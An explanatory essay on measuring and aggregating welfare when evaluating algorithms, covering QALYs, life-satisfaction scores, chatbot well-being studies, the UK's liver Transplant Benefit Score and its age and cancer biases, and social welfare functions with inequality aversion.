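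Governments use people's willingness to pay for lower risk to decide how much to spend on safety. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. It is not a price at which anyone would agree to die. Economists estimate it from surveys and from the extra wages that workers get for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023. At that value, a safety rule for driverless cars that costs $50 million and prevents five deaths is worth adopting, because its benefit is $66 million.

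Agencies normally use one figure for everyone in the country, so that safety spending does not depend on wealth. That figure is the same whether the person who dies loses two months of life or fifty years. The US Environmental Protection Agency once tried a value 37 per cent lower for people over 70 and dropped it in 2003 after protests.

### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists count years instead of lives, and adjust them for health. One quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year in full health. The formula is

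QALYs = q₁ × t₁ + q₂ × t₂ + …

Each t is the length of a period in years and each q is the quality of health during it, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. Suppose a patient with an undetected eye disease would live 20 years at a quality of 0.7, which makes 14 QALYs. If software finds the disease early, the patient has 10 years at 0.9 and 10 at 0.8, which makes 17 QALYs, a gain of 3. If finding and treating each such patient costs £30,000, each QALY gained costs £10,000. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence long regarded anything below £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY as good value.

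To find q, researchers often ask members of the public to imagine having a condition. If someone considers ten years with the condition as good as eight in full health, q is 0.8. To make different people's answers comparable, researchers count a year in full health as equally valuable for everyone.

Critics object that QALYs disadvantage disabled people. Suppose two patients have the same dangerous infection, and treatment would give either of them 20 more years. One is paralysed and has a quality-of-life score of 0.6, while the other has a score of 1. Saving the paralysed patient yields 12 QALYs and saving the other yields 20, so a hospital that can treat only one and maximizes QALYs will let the paralysed patient die. The philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy", because people who already have the misfortune of a disability also get lower priority for treatment. The quality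 scores are also suspect, since people without a disability tend to rate life with it lower than disabled people do.

Defenders reply that health agencies use QALYs to choose between treatments, not between individual patients. This only partly answers the objection, because a drug that prolongs the lives of people with a lasting disability will still score lower than one that adds as many years to the lives of people without one.

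Using disabled people's own ratings would raise the scores, but it would also shrink the measured benefit of preventing disability. If a year with paralysis is scored at 0.6, preventing 20 years of it gains 8 QALYs, but if paralysed people rate their lives at 1, preventing it gains none. Jenkins and Nericcio also warn about adaptive preferences, meaning that people get used to bad conditions and stop reporting them. This need not trouble a hedonist, for whom someone who has adapted and feels well really is better off.

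Another option is to value every added year of life equally and use q only for improvements in health. The two patients with the infection then tie. But a treatment that adds ten years of life with severe side effects scores as well as one that adds ten good years.

Peter Singer and colleagues defended QALYs more directly in 1995. They argued that self-interested people who did not know whether they would be disabled would choose the policy that produces the most QALYs, because it offers each of them the best prospects. But people might give up some of those prospects to be sure of an equal chance of rescue. American regulators sided with the critics in a 2024 rule that bars health organisations receiving federal money from denying or limiting care based on measures that place a lower value on extending life because of a disability.

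### Life-satisfaction scores

QALYs cover only health, and Jenkins and Nericcio point out that it is unclear what should replace health in the formula for a system that helps to sentence criminals. Life satisfaction is a broader measure, based on surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. British Treasury guidance from 2021 values one extra point for one person for one year at about £13,000. If a chatbot raised the satisfaction of 100,000 users by 0.1 points for a year, the benefit would be £130 million, but a survey error of 0.1 points would change the estimate by the same amount.

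The calculation assumes that a step from 3 to 4 is as large as one from 8 to 9 and everyone uses the scale the same way. Jenkins and Nericcio doubt that the scores track welfare at all, because people under despotic governments sometimes report high well-being.

Using the scores also means taking a side in the dispute between theories of welfare. The working paper *Life satisfaction theories* argues that treating life satisfaction as welfare amounts to a desire theory about life as a whole. Someone who is cheerful every day but has failed at everything they cared about might report low life satisfaction. Ng (1997), in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, urged economists to study happiness instead of preferences and to accept that amounts of happiness can be measured and compared between people.

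### Jenkins and Nericcio's metrics for machine learning

Jenkins and Nericcio want metrics for AI systems that do not depend on any one of these scales. They base their Human Impact Scorecard on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges lives by what people are really free to do and be. For example, someone who never criticises the government still has freedom of speech if they could safely do so.

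Their list has twelve capabilities, including a full life, bodily health, affiliation with other people, play, and control over one's material conditions. They added a healthy natural environment themselves. They expect people with different moral theories to be able to accept the list, though they acknowledge a strict utilitarian may see it as an unnecessary detour.

To fill in a scorecard, an evaluator identifies the goals of the field where the system will be used, picks the capabilities closest to those goals, and finds an established metric for each capability. Jenkins and Nericcio suggest life expectancy for a full life, adult literacy for imagination and thought, time spent with friends for affiliation, and the share of income spent on rent for control over material conditions. Some of their metrics measure what people do more than what they are free to do. Cinema attendance, for example,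 is a weak sign of the freedom to play.

In one example, a hospital is choosing between two programs that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal scans. With either program, a missed case means that the patient loses 2 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), treatment is 12 per cent less successful, and staff spend six hours dealing with the error. A false alarm takes three hours of staff time. The choice depends on how many errors each program makes, which the scorecard leaves out.

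Suppose program B misses five fewer patients than program A but raises 200 more false alarms. B then saves 10 QALYs and uses 570 more hours of staff time. If an hour costs £40, the hospital pays £2,280 per QALY, which is cheap, so it should buy B. This calculation is possible only because health services already have an exchange rate between money and QALYs. It leaves out the success of treatment because failed treatment is presumably one reason patients lose QALYs, so including both would count the same harm twice.

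### Recent studies of AI and well-being

Researchers have since begun to measure how chatbots affect users' well-being. The results depend on the measure and the baseline. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared talking to a chatbot with journaling and found that the conversations improved how people felt at the time.

The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which AI companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with another person, but the human partner had the advantage of having briefly met the participant face to face.

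Over longer periods the findings are less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and users who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing human company.

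The link was weak, at about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of involvement. Zhang and colleagues measured involvement, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the link may exist because lonely people turned to chatbots. Their measure of well-being also covers social life, so people who spend more time with others may score higher partly by definition.

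Kirk and colleagues' trial is better evidence of cause. Surprisingly, people who spent the month discussing personal and emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the political group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same, so emotional conversations may not have done harm. But this second comparison is less reliable, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

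### Whether every value has a common measure

Jenkins and Nericcio's last example is a choice between two face recognition systems for a secure building. In their illustrative figures, product A saves 2.1 QALYs and product B saves 1.7. A also makes people feel safer, but it needs more detailed images and other biometric data, and people rate their discomfort about privacy at 7 out of 10 with A and 3 out of 10 with B. Discomfort is a doubtful proxy for lost privacy, since someone who does not know that a system has stored their face feels no discomfort about it.

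Many philosophers think better proxies would not remove the difficulty. They call two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Suppose an official has studied the two products and cannot say that either is better. If they were equal, a slight improvement in A, say to 2.15 QALYs, would make A the better choice. Yet the official may still be unable to say which is better, which suggests that the products were not equal and that neither was better. Joseph Raz concluded that such options cannot be compared, while Ruth Chang argued that they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

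Jenkins and Nericcio hope that averages over large populations will help. Averages do reduce uncertainty about how many QALYs a system saves or how many people it upsets, but they don't determine how much privacy a QALY is worth.

The main reply is that the official still has to buy something. Choosing B means giving up 0.4 QALYs to avoid four points of discomfort, which treats each point as worth at least 0.1 QALYs. Jenkins and Nericcio call A's advantage in QALYs marginal, but calling about five months of healthy life marginal already involves weighing it against something. The philosopher Jake Nebel attributes a similar idea about people to John Broome, that in judging whether one person's benefit counts for more than another's, we also settle how the two benefits compare. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) derived a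 weighted sum of individual welfare from a few assumptions about rational and ethical preferences. He added that the weights may rest on facts or on value judgements, depending on how much is known about the people concerned.

An implied weight shows what somebody chose, perhaps in a hurry, but not that the choice was right. Still, a consequentialist has a practical reason to make such weights explicit, because inconsistent weights can lead to worse outcomes overall. Suppose one department gives up 2 QALYs to avoid ten points of discomfort, while another refuses to give up half a QALY to avoid ten points. If both had decided the other way, people would have gained 1.5 QALYs with the same total discomfort. This argument assumes that points of discomfort add up across people, but it doesn't require knowing the correct exchange rate between discomfort and QALYs.

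Broome explains hard cases by arguing that "better than" is vague, much as "bald" is. On that view, an evaluator can use a range of weights, as with cost ratios. If every reasonable weight lies between 0.02 and 0.08 QALYs per point of discomfort, product A is better throughout the range. If reasonable weights run from 0.05 to 0.2, the ranking changes at 0.1, and the official has to decide whether to use a weight above or below that figure.

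## A worked case: allocating donated livers in the United Kingdom

Few public bodies write down what they want an algorithm to maximise. NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the United Kingdom, did so on 20 March 2018, when it changed how it allocates livers. According to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aim is to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce the number of people who die waiting for one. At the end of March 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant counted 781 people on the waiting list.

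Under the old rules, the local transplant centre had first choice of a liver and usually gave it to its sickest suitable patient. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes three alternatives that planners compared with this system. Allocation by need favours the patient who would die soonest without a transplant. Allocation by utility, in transplant doctors' narrow sense of the word, favours the patient who would live longest after one. Allocation by benefit favours the patient whose life a transplant would extend the most.

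Suppose one liver would suit three patients. Carol would live 0.2 years without it and 1 year with it, Dev 3 years without it and 4.8 with it, and Ewa 1 year without it and 4.5 with it. Carol ranks first by need, Dev by utility, and Ewa by benefit, since she would gain 3.5 years, compared with 1.8 for Dev and 0.8 for Carol.

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the scheme's developers simulated each rule on the records of past patients. They compared the rules by deaths on the waiting list and years that patients lived, and chose the one based on transplant benefit.

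### The Transplant Benefit Score

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines transplant benefit as a patient's expected survival with the liver on offer, minus their expected survival without a transplant. A computer calculates this Transplant Benefit Score for each eligible patient from 16 facts about the patient, including age and blood test results, and six about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

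The score counts survival only up to five years, and commentators describe this limit in different ways. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, first describe the score as a difference in survival time and later as a difference in the chance of surviving five years. Published scores are in days and often exceed 1,000, so they cannot be differences between two probabilities. They fit this formula:

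score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

The distinction matters because two patients with the same chance of surviving five years can have very different scores. Suppose each has a 40 per cent chance of living five years without a transplant, and would expect to live 4.5 of the next five years with one. If the first patient does not survive the five years without a transplant, she would die after six months. Her expected survival without one is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.3 years, and the benefit of a transplant is 2.2 years. If the second patient would instead die after four years, her expected survival without a transplant is 4.4 years and the benefit is 0.1 years.

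Other rules limit when the score is used. The most urgent patients come first, and children have priority for some livers. For most other adults, the computer then randomly picks one of two lists. It picks the main list, ranked by score, with a 90 per cent chance, and a list of patients with less common complications, ranked by waiting time, with a 10 per cent chance. The score applies only to livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the liver goes to a transplant centre, which chooses the patient.

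As a result, the score allocates fewer livers than its prominence suggests. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 6,623 transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years. About 2,400 of the livers went to named patients on the main list.

### Why older patients score higher

In a 2024 study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, Attia and colleagues modelled the scores of patients at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. They used records of 1,808 people who were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, together with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over had a median predicted survival of 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. For patients aged 25 to 49, the figures were 861 and 1,573 days. The median score was 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger. (These differ slightly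 from the gaps between the survival figures, because the median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians.)

Both groups had a median score of 56 on UKELD, the standard British index of liver disease severity, which doctors calculate from blood tests. Yet some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and Eurotransplant schemes that Attia and colleagues examined did not rank patients by age.

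Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Attia and colleagues' figures are less absolute, but they also show younger patients scoring lower. Only a quarter of the younger patients scored above 1,095, while three quarters of the older ones scored above 1,116.

The five-year limit produces much of this pattern. Most patients who receive a liver live for nearly all of the five years (about 1,826 days), so predicted survival with a transplant hardly varies. For the middle half of older patients, predicted survival spanned only 65 days with a transplant, but 329 days without one. For the middle half of younger patients, the spans were 89 and 716 days. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how soon patients are predicted to die without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues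 call this ironic, because predicting survival after a transplant was supposed to be the score's main advantage over the old system.

All these figures are predictions, and Attia and colleagues warn that biases in the waiting-list data may distort them. The developers had to estimate survival without a transplant from people still waiting, who may differ from those who had already received one.

### What a longer horizon would change

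The table shows how the comparison could change if the score counted more years. The first row uses Attia and colleagues' medians. The other rows are illustrative and assume that younger patients live much longer after a successful transplant.

| Years after the offer | Older: years lived with / without transplant | Younger: years lived with / without transplant | Older: total gain so far | Younger: total gain so far |
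|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 4.4 / 0.7 | 4.3 / 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 6 to 10 | 3.5 / 0.1 | 4.0 / 0.8 | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| 11 to 20 | 4.0 / 0 | 7.0 / 0.5 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| 21 to 40 | 1.0 / 0 | 8.0 / 0 | 12.0 | 19.6 |

On these assumptions, the older patient would still be ahead if the score counted ten years instead of five. The younger patient moves ahead only when the score counts close to twenty years, and gains far more over a lifetime. The exact crossover point depends on the assumed figures, but after the fifth year the younger patient needs to make up only 611 days, the gap between the two median scores.

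A patient group had warned of the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Narayanan and colleagues quote its objection that the cap "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger people. The group added that children had priority for small livers, but young adults would have to compete with everyone else. It also argued that a long wait particularly harms a young person's career and family prospects.

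The developers chose five years because they had data for that period and lacked longer follow-up. The cap gives every day full weight for five years and none afterwards, but an evaluator who maximises expected value cannot treat an uncertain benefit as zero. Even a rough estimate of later survival, discounted for uncertainty if necessary, would probably have better served the aim of gaining more years of life. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, argues that more data are now available and calls for greater emphasis on years gained after the fifth.

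### Patients with liver cancer

The scheme also gave unexpectedly low priority to people with liver cancer. In its first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, the score rarely directed livers to them. In 2023 Attia, Rowe and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that the score predicted longer survival without a transplant for patients with cancer than for otherwise identical patients without cancer.

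Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the error arose because the developers built separate models for the two groups from different data sources. The cancer patients in the data may have been younger or otherwise healthier. The fault appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both models, so no single coefficient would have revealed it.

Other researchers replied to the criticism in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, these researchers argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers, and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. That could justify giving some of them lower priority, but not predicting that a patient would live longer because of having cancer.

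NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates on 4 October 2022. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. In April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the 2022 update had worked as intended.

Other scoring systems also handle cancer poorly. The same reader cites Qu and Schmelzle, who pointed out problems with MELD, an index of need used in several countries. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes a benefit score that uses one model for both groups, which would avoid the mismatch between separate models. It also acknowledges that doctors have not yet agreed whether benefit should guide allocation.

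### The evidence in the scheme's favour

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years. Patients also survived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplants did not worsen. Attia and colleagues criticise the score but also credit the scheme with reducing short-term deaths on the list and evening out the death rate between age groups.

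Later results are less clear. In its ninety-month review, completed in October 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant reported that between 6 and 12 per cent of patients under the scheme died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before the scheme. Within two years of joining, the range was 9 to 14 per cent under the scheme and 12 to 14 per cent before it. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly.

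These comparisons may make the scheme look worse than it is, because there were fewer livers to allocate. New registrations stayed at just under 1,170 a year, but transplants from deceased donors fell from 1,017 in the year before the scheme to an average of about 880 a year during it. The pandemic, which temporarily closed several centres, probably explains part of the fall. Fewer transplants for the same number of new patients would normally lead to more deaths on the list.

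The results might also overstate the score's benefit, because NHS Blood and Transplant introduced it at the same time as national offering, which lets a very ill patient in one region receive a liver from another. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national offering, together with better prediction of need, accounts for the fall in deaths. To separate the effects, researchers would have to compare the score with a simpler measure of need under the same national system.

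Even if the score reduced deaths, it may not have increased years of life. A count of deaths gives the same weight to a patient who would have gained 12 years and to one who would have gained 19.6. On the illustrative figures above, saving seven younger patients gains 137 years, more than the 120 gained by saving ten older ones. Two years of follow-up is too short to show this difference, because most of the younger patients' extra years come much later.

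### Errors in the metric and objections to maximising

A consequentialist has reason to object to the five-year cap because it works against the scheme's own aim. The scheme is meant to save years of life but counts only days within five years, which is another mismatch between target and construct. The cancer error arose instead because the model predicted survival without a transplant badly. A scheme that ranked patients purely by need would have made the same error if it had relied on that prediction.

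The score also leaves out quality of life. One patient in the joint statement waited more than three years and by the second year could do little except nap on the sofa. Another had made a plan to end their own life if things got any worse. The score counts each day of such a wait the same as a day in good health, so the longer someone can survive in that state, the lower their priority.

Counting quality would help younger patients even within the five-year limit. If life on the waiting list has a quality of 0.4 and life after a transplant 0.8, Attia and colleagues' survival figures give the older patient a gain of 0.8 × 1,599 − 0.4 × 263 = 1,174 quality-adjusted days, and the younger patient a gain of 0.8 × 1,573 − 0.4 × 861 = 914. The older patient still gains more, but by 260 days instead of more than 600.

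A less obvious fault is that the score compares having this liver with never having a transplant, although a patient who misses today's offer may receive another later. Suppose a second liver will arrive in a year, and the older patient has a 25 per cent chance of surviving until then, while the younger has an 85 per cent chance. If a transplant gains the older patient 12 years and the younger 19.6, whenever it takes place, treating the younger first yields an expected total of 19.6 + 0.25 × 12 = 22.6 years, and treating the older first yields 12 + 0.85 × 19.6 = 28.7 years.

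So a planner who wants the most years of life may still have good reason to treat the older patient first, and simply removing the cap could make results worse. But this argument works only if the younger patient gets the second liver. If another older patient with a higher score joins the list before each new liver becomes available, the younger patient can keep missing out until it is too late for a transplant.

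Other objections are about fairness and would remain even if the score measured life-years perfectly. A score that counted whole lifetimes might pass over a 65-year-old with nine months to live in favour of a 30-year-old who could wait two years. Some people would call that unfair to the older patient, who is in more immediate danger. Others would welcome it because the younger patient has had less of a life so far. The patient group appealed to that idea in 2015 when it wrote that younger patients had not yet had the chance to live their lives.

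Some patients also think the cause of an illness should matter. Trivedi said they found the age effect especially unfair because younger people are often born with liver disease or develop it as children, while older people more often develop it through habits such as drinking. A maximiser considers the cause only if it affects future results, and could likewise use a forecast of whether someone will drink again if it improved predictions of survival. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* identifies greater benefit from scarce organs as the main advantage of such forecasts. Someone who thinks patients deserve equal treatment whatever their habits would reject even accurate forecasts.

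Narayanan and colleagues think automation favours utilitarian reasoning because it is easier to calculate. They want the public to decide democratically whether to have a benefit-maximising scheme, and do not oppose one outright. They also describe how Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis, discovered the score by accident and learned that her doctors could not override it and she could not appeal. Those are faults in how the scheme is run, and NHS Blood and Transplant could correct them whatever it chose to maximise.

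### The planned replacement

A formal review of the scheme finished in 2025. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease usually diagnosed in the twenties or thirties, responded to a draft that September. According to its response, *NLOS*, the draft recommended a simpler score based on need, with measures that could include quality of life. The draft also proposed that the score should stop using age as an unadjusted variable, that patients with some diagnoses should get extra points, and that patients should be able to calculate their own scores and appeal.

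The charity welcomed most of this but asked that, until a new system had been shown to be fair, transplant centres keep their freedom to allocate livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Doctors had used that freedom to help patients who waited a long time under the score. The charity also worried about delay, since the review had found that some changes agreed more than five years earlier were still not in place.

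NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported in November that its statisticians were studying the likely effects of the recommendations. In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026, Manas (2025) announced that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote both of Attia's studies, and the statistician Lisa Mumford would lead the changes. The old score remained in use, and *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026) still describes it as the basis for offering livers from brain-dead donors to patients on the ordinary waiting list.

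A score based on need would probably remove most of the age gap, because older and younger patients in Attia and colleagues' study were equally ill. It would not give younger patients the advantage that a score counting whole lifetimes would. Unless another rule set a minimum benefit, it would also give the liver in the earlier example to Carol, who would gain less than ten months from it.

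## Adding up benefits and harms across people

Planners who maximise years of life treat a year as equally valuable whoever lives it. If they can give 20 extra years to one patient or ten each to two patients, the totals are equal, so their aim gives them no reason to prefer either option. Card and Smith point out that any social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's welfare into one number, will give the same score to some very different distributions. Anyone who uses such a function also assumes that welfare can be compared between people.

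### A family of social welfare functions

Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, credit the economist Anthony Atkinson with a family of functions that differ only in one parameter, the inequality aversion η:

W = Σ u^(1−η) / (1−η)

Here u is one person's welfare, and Σ adds up the results for everyone. When η is 0, W is the plain sum. When η is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists instead use the sum of the logarithms of u, which gives the same ranking as multiplying everyone's welfare together. As η grows without limit, the ranking comes to depend only on the welfare of the worst-off person.

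Suppose policy P gives two people welfare of 100 and 16, and policy Q gives them 64 and 36. At η = 0.5, W is twice the sum of the square roots, which is 2 × (10 + 4) = 28 for P and 2 × (8 + 6) = 28 for Q. The table converts each policy's score into the level of welfare that would produce the same score if both people had it.

| η | What the ranking depends on | P | Q | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
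| 0 | Sum | 58 | 50 | P |
| 0.5 | Sum of square roots | 49 | 49 | Tie |
| 1 | Product | 40 | 48 | Q |
| 2 | Sum of reciprocals (lower is better) | 27.6 | 46.1 | Q |
| No limit | Worst-off person | 16 | 36 | Q |

Replacing P with Q takes 36 units from the better-off person and gives the other only 20. The economist Arthur Okun compared such transfers to carrying water in a leaky bucket, and η determines how much leakage is acceptable. A small gain for someone with 16 units counts 4^η times as much as the same gain for someone with 64, which is twice as much when η is 0.5 and 16 times as much when η is 2.

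The plain sum ignores where people start. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) uses it in a model of aid in which everyone's welfare lies between 0 and 1 and each recipient gains the same fixed amount, up to the maximum of 1. If that amount is 0.2, raising one person from 0.1 to 0.3 adds as much to the sum as raising another from 0.7 to 0.9. If everyone's welfare is multiplied together instead, helping the poorer person triples the score, while helping the richer one raises it by 29 per cent.

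Utilitarians can still favour a more equal distribution of money, because an extra pound usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Suppose the figures for P and Q were incomes in thousands of pounds, and welfare were the square root of income. Total welfare would then be 14 under either policy, so a utilitarian would be indifferent even though P produces more income. An evaluator who also gives extra weight to the welfare of worse-off people is making a separate moral judgement. They should not justify it by saying that an extra pound does less for the rich, because the welfare figures already include that effect.

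### What the formula assumes about the numbers

A sum needs only a common unit of welfare, but the other members of the family also need a meaningful zero. Adding 100 to every figure in the example changes P to 200 and 116 and Q to 164 and 136. The product is now higher for P, at 23,200 against 22,304, although nobody's gains or losses have changed. A company that rates its users' satisfaction from 1 to 5 could therefore reverse a decision by switching to a scale from 101 to 105.

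Pardeshi and colleagues' method also works with two other families. Kolm functions depend on absolute gaps in welfare, so adding the same amount to everyone never changes the ranking. Gini functions weight people by their rank. In the example, Q ranks higher if the worse-off person's welfare has more than 1.8 times the weight of the better-off person's. When these weights fall from the worst off to the best off, Gini functions satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle, which *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes this way: a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person is always an improvement if it leaves their ranks unchanged.

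Another approach is to subtract a penalty for inequality from average welfare. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes it in its survey of welfare measures. If the penalty is a constant k times people's average distance from the mean, P scores 58 − 42k and Q scores 50 − 14k, so Q ranks higher when k is above about 0.29. With two people and k = 1, the score equals the worst-off person's welfare. If k is 2, P scores −26, while a policy that leaves both people at 16 scores 16. That policy ranks above P even though, compared with P, it harms one person and helps nobody. Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Atkinson's family avoids the objection because W always rises when one person gains and nobody loses.

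Evaluators also have to decide whether to apply the function to people's expected benefits or their actual benefits. Suppose two patients need a treatment that only one can have, and it is worth 1 unit to either. If the hospital tosses a coin, each has an expected benefit of 0.5, and the product is 0.25. If it chooses one patient outright, the expected benefits are 1 and 0, and the product is 0. Either way, the actual benefits are 1 and 0. Pardeshi and colleagues use expected benefits, partly because the product of actual benefits is 0 whenever anyone goes without.

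### The case for the sum

John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up welfare. As Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, his theorem assumes that society's choices between uncertain prospects should be consistent in the way expected-value reasoning requires, and that society should be indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

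The economist Peter Diamond challenged the first assumption in 1967. On Harsanyi's view, tossing a coin for the treatment is no better than simply giving it to one of the patients, since the expected sum is 1 in both cases. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both patients a fair chance. Harsanyi's supporters can reply that a lottery has value only through its effects, such as less resentment and less favouritism, and that an evaluator should count those effects directly.

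Harsanyi also argued from impartiality. Someone with an equal chance of being either person in the example can expect 58 units under P and 50 under Q, so they have reason to choose P. John Rawls disagreed because he thought people behind his veil of ignorance should not assume equal chances, and would protect themselves against the worst position because they would have to live with the result.

### The separateness of persons

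Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It makes sense to bear pain at the dentist's to avoid worse pain later, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Rawls thought utilitarians wrongly apply this reasoning to a whole society, as if it were one person. Robert Nozick similarly objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that when a policy harms one person to help others, there is no larger being who gains overall. In the example, the person with 16 units under P gets nothing from the other person's 100.

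Nozick used the objection to defend strong individual rights. Rawls, who shared the objection, proposed that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off group, provided that basic liberties and fair opportunities are secure. His principle concerns income and other resources more than welfare, and applies to a society's main institutions. Computer scientists who call any rule that favours the worst-off person "Rawlsian" borrow only part of his principle.

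Utilitarians reply that they add up welfare because each person matters equally, and that this does not require treating society as a single person. The people who would gain are separate persons too, and refusing to count their gains would not show them more respect. Rules that are averse to inequality also involve trade-offs between people. Multiplying welfare levels instead of adding them still lets one person's gain outweigh another's loss, though at a different rate. Maximizing the welfare of the worst-off person does so at an extreme rate, since a tiny gain for that person outweighs any losses that leave everyone else above that person's level.

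Another reply is that everyone may gain in the long run from policies that maximise the sum, if different people lose each time. This is plausible for a city that decides thousands of small planning disputes, but much less so for a hiring program that keeps rejecting the same applicants.

### Many small benefits and one grave harm

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television station's transmitter room, getting painful electric shocks. To free him immediately, his rescuers would have to interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. With enough viewers, their small pleasures add up to more than his pain, yet most people think the rescuers should stop the broadcast.

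Inequality aversion gives only limited protection against tiny benefits to many people outweighing a severe harm to one. Suppose an app has ten million users with a welfare of 100. A new feature would raise each of them by 0.001 units but lower one other person from 100 to 1. The feature increases the sum of welfare, because the users gain 10,000 units in total and the other person loses 99. It also increases the product, because the users' logarithms rise by about 100 in total and the other person's falls by 4.6. With inequality aversion set at η = 2, the feature still wins narrowly. At η = 3 it loses by a wide margin, but it would win again with a billion users, and for any fixed η, enough tiny benefits will outweigh this harm.

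Utilitarians have several answers. An evaluator should first check that a benefit of 0.001 units is real, since a slightly faster app may make no difference to how anyone's life goes. People are also poor at imagining large numbers, so their reaction to the case may be unreliable. And almost everyone accepts similar trade-offs elsewhere. The philosopher Alastair Norcross pointed out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet few people would ban fast driving, even though each driver gains only a little time from it.

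The comparison with driving works best when nobody knows in advance who will suffer. If any of the ten million users could have been the victim, each faced an expected loss of about 0.00001 units for a gain of 0.001, and would have had good reason to accept the risk. That reasoning does not apply to a victim the company can already identify, such as a woman whose violent former partner will use the feature to find her.

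Some philosophers, including Alex Voorhoeve, would therefore add up only claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest opposing claim. Many broken legs might outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could. This matches common judgements better than adding up every claim does. However, somebody has to decide when a claim is too weak to count, and a slight change in one harm can then make millions of smaller claims relevant or irrelevant.

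### Floors, questions and emergencies

An evaluator can also maximise the sum while setting a minimum for each person's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with data on which chatbot answers people preferred. They estimated how much each of 2,387 people would gain or lose from a model's answers, compared with choosing at random between the two answers on offer. The model with the highest sum left some people worse off than random choice would have. When the researchers imposed a minimum, nobody fell below it, but average welfare dropped, and dropped further as the minimum rose. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences.

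Their floors are equivalent to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Someone still has to choose that minimum, and if it is high, one person's objection can leave everybody else much worse off. The estimates also assume that people who choose more consistently care more, but some people are inconsistent because they answer surveys less carefully.

Developers commonly train chatbots on pooled comparisons from many people, without recording who made them. Under the assumptions in Wojtowicz and colleagues' study, this has the same effect on everyone's welfare as answering each question the way one randomly chosen person would prefer. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer answer A, by 1 unit each, and 40 strongly prefer answer B, by 5 units each. B has the higher total, 200 units to 60. But if people always choose the answer they prefer, a model trained this way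 will give answer A 60 per cent of the time.

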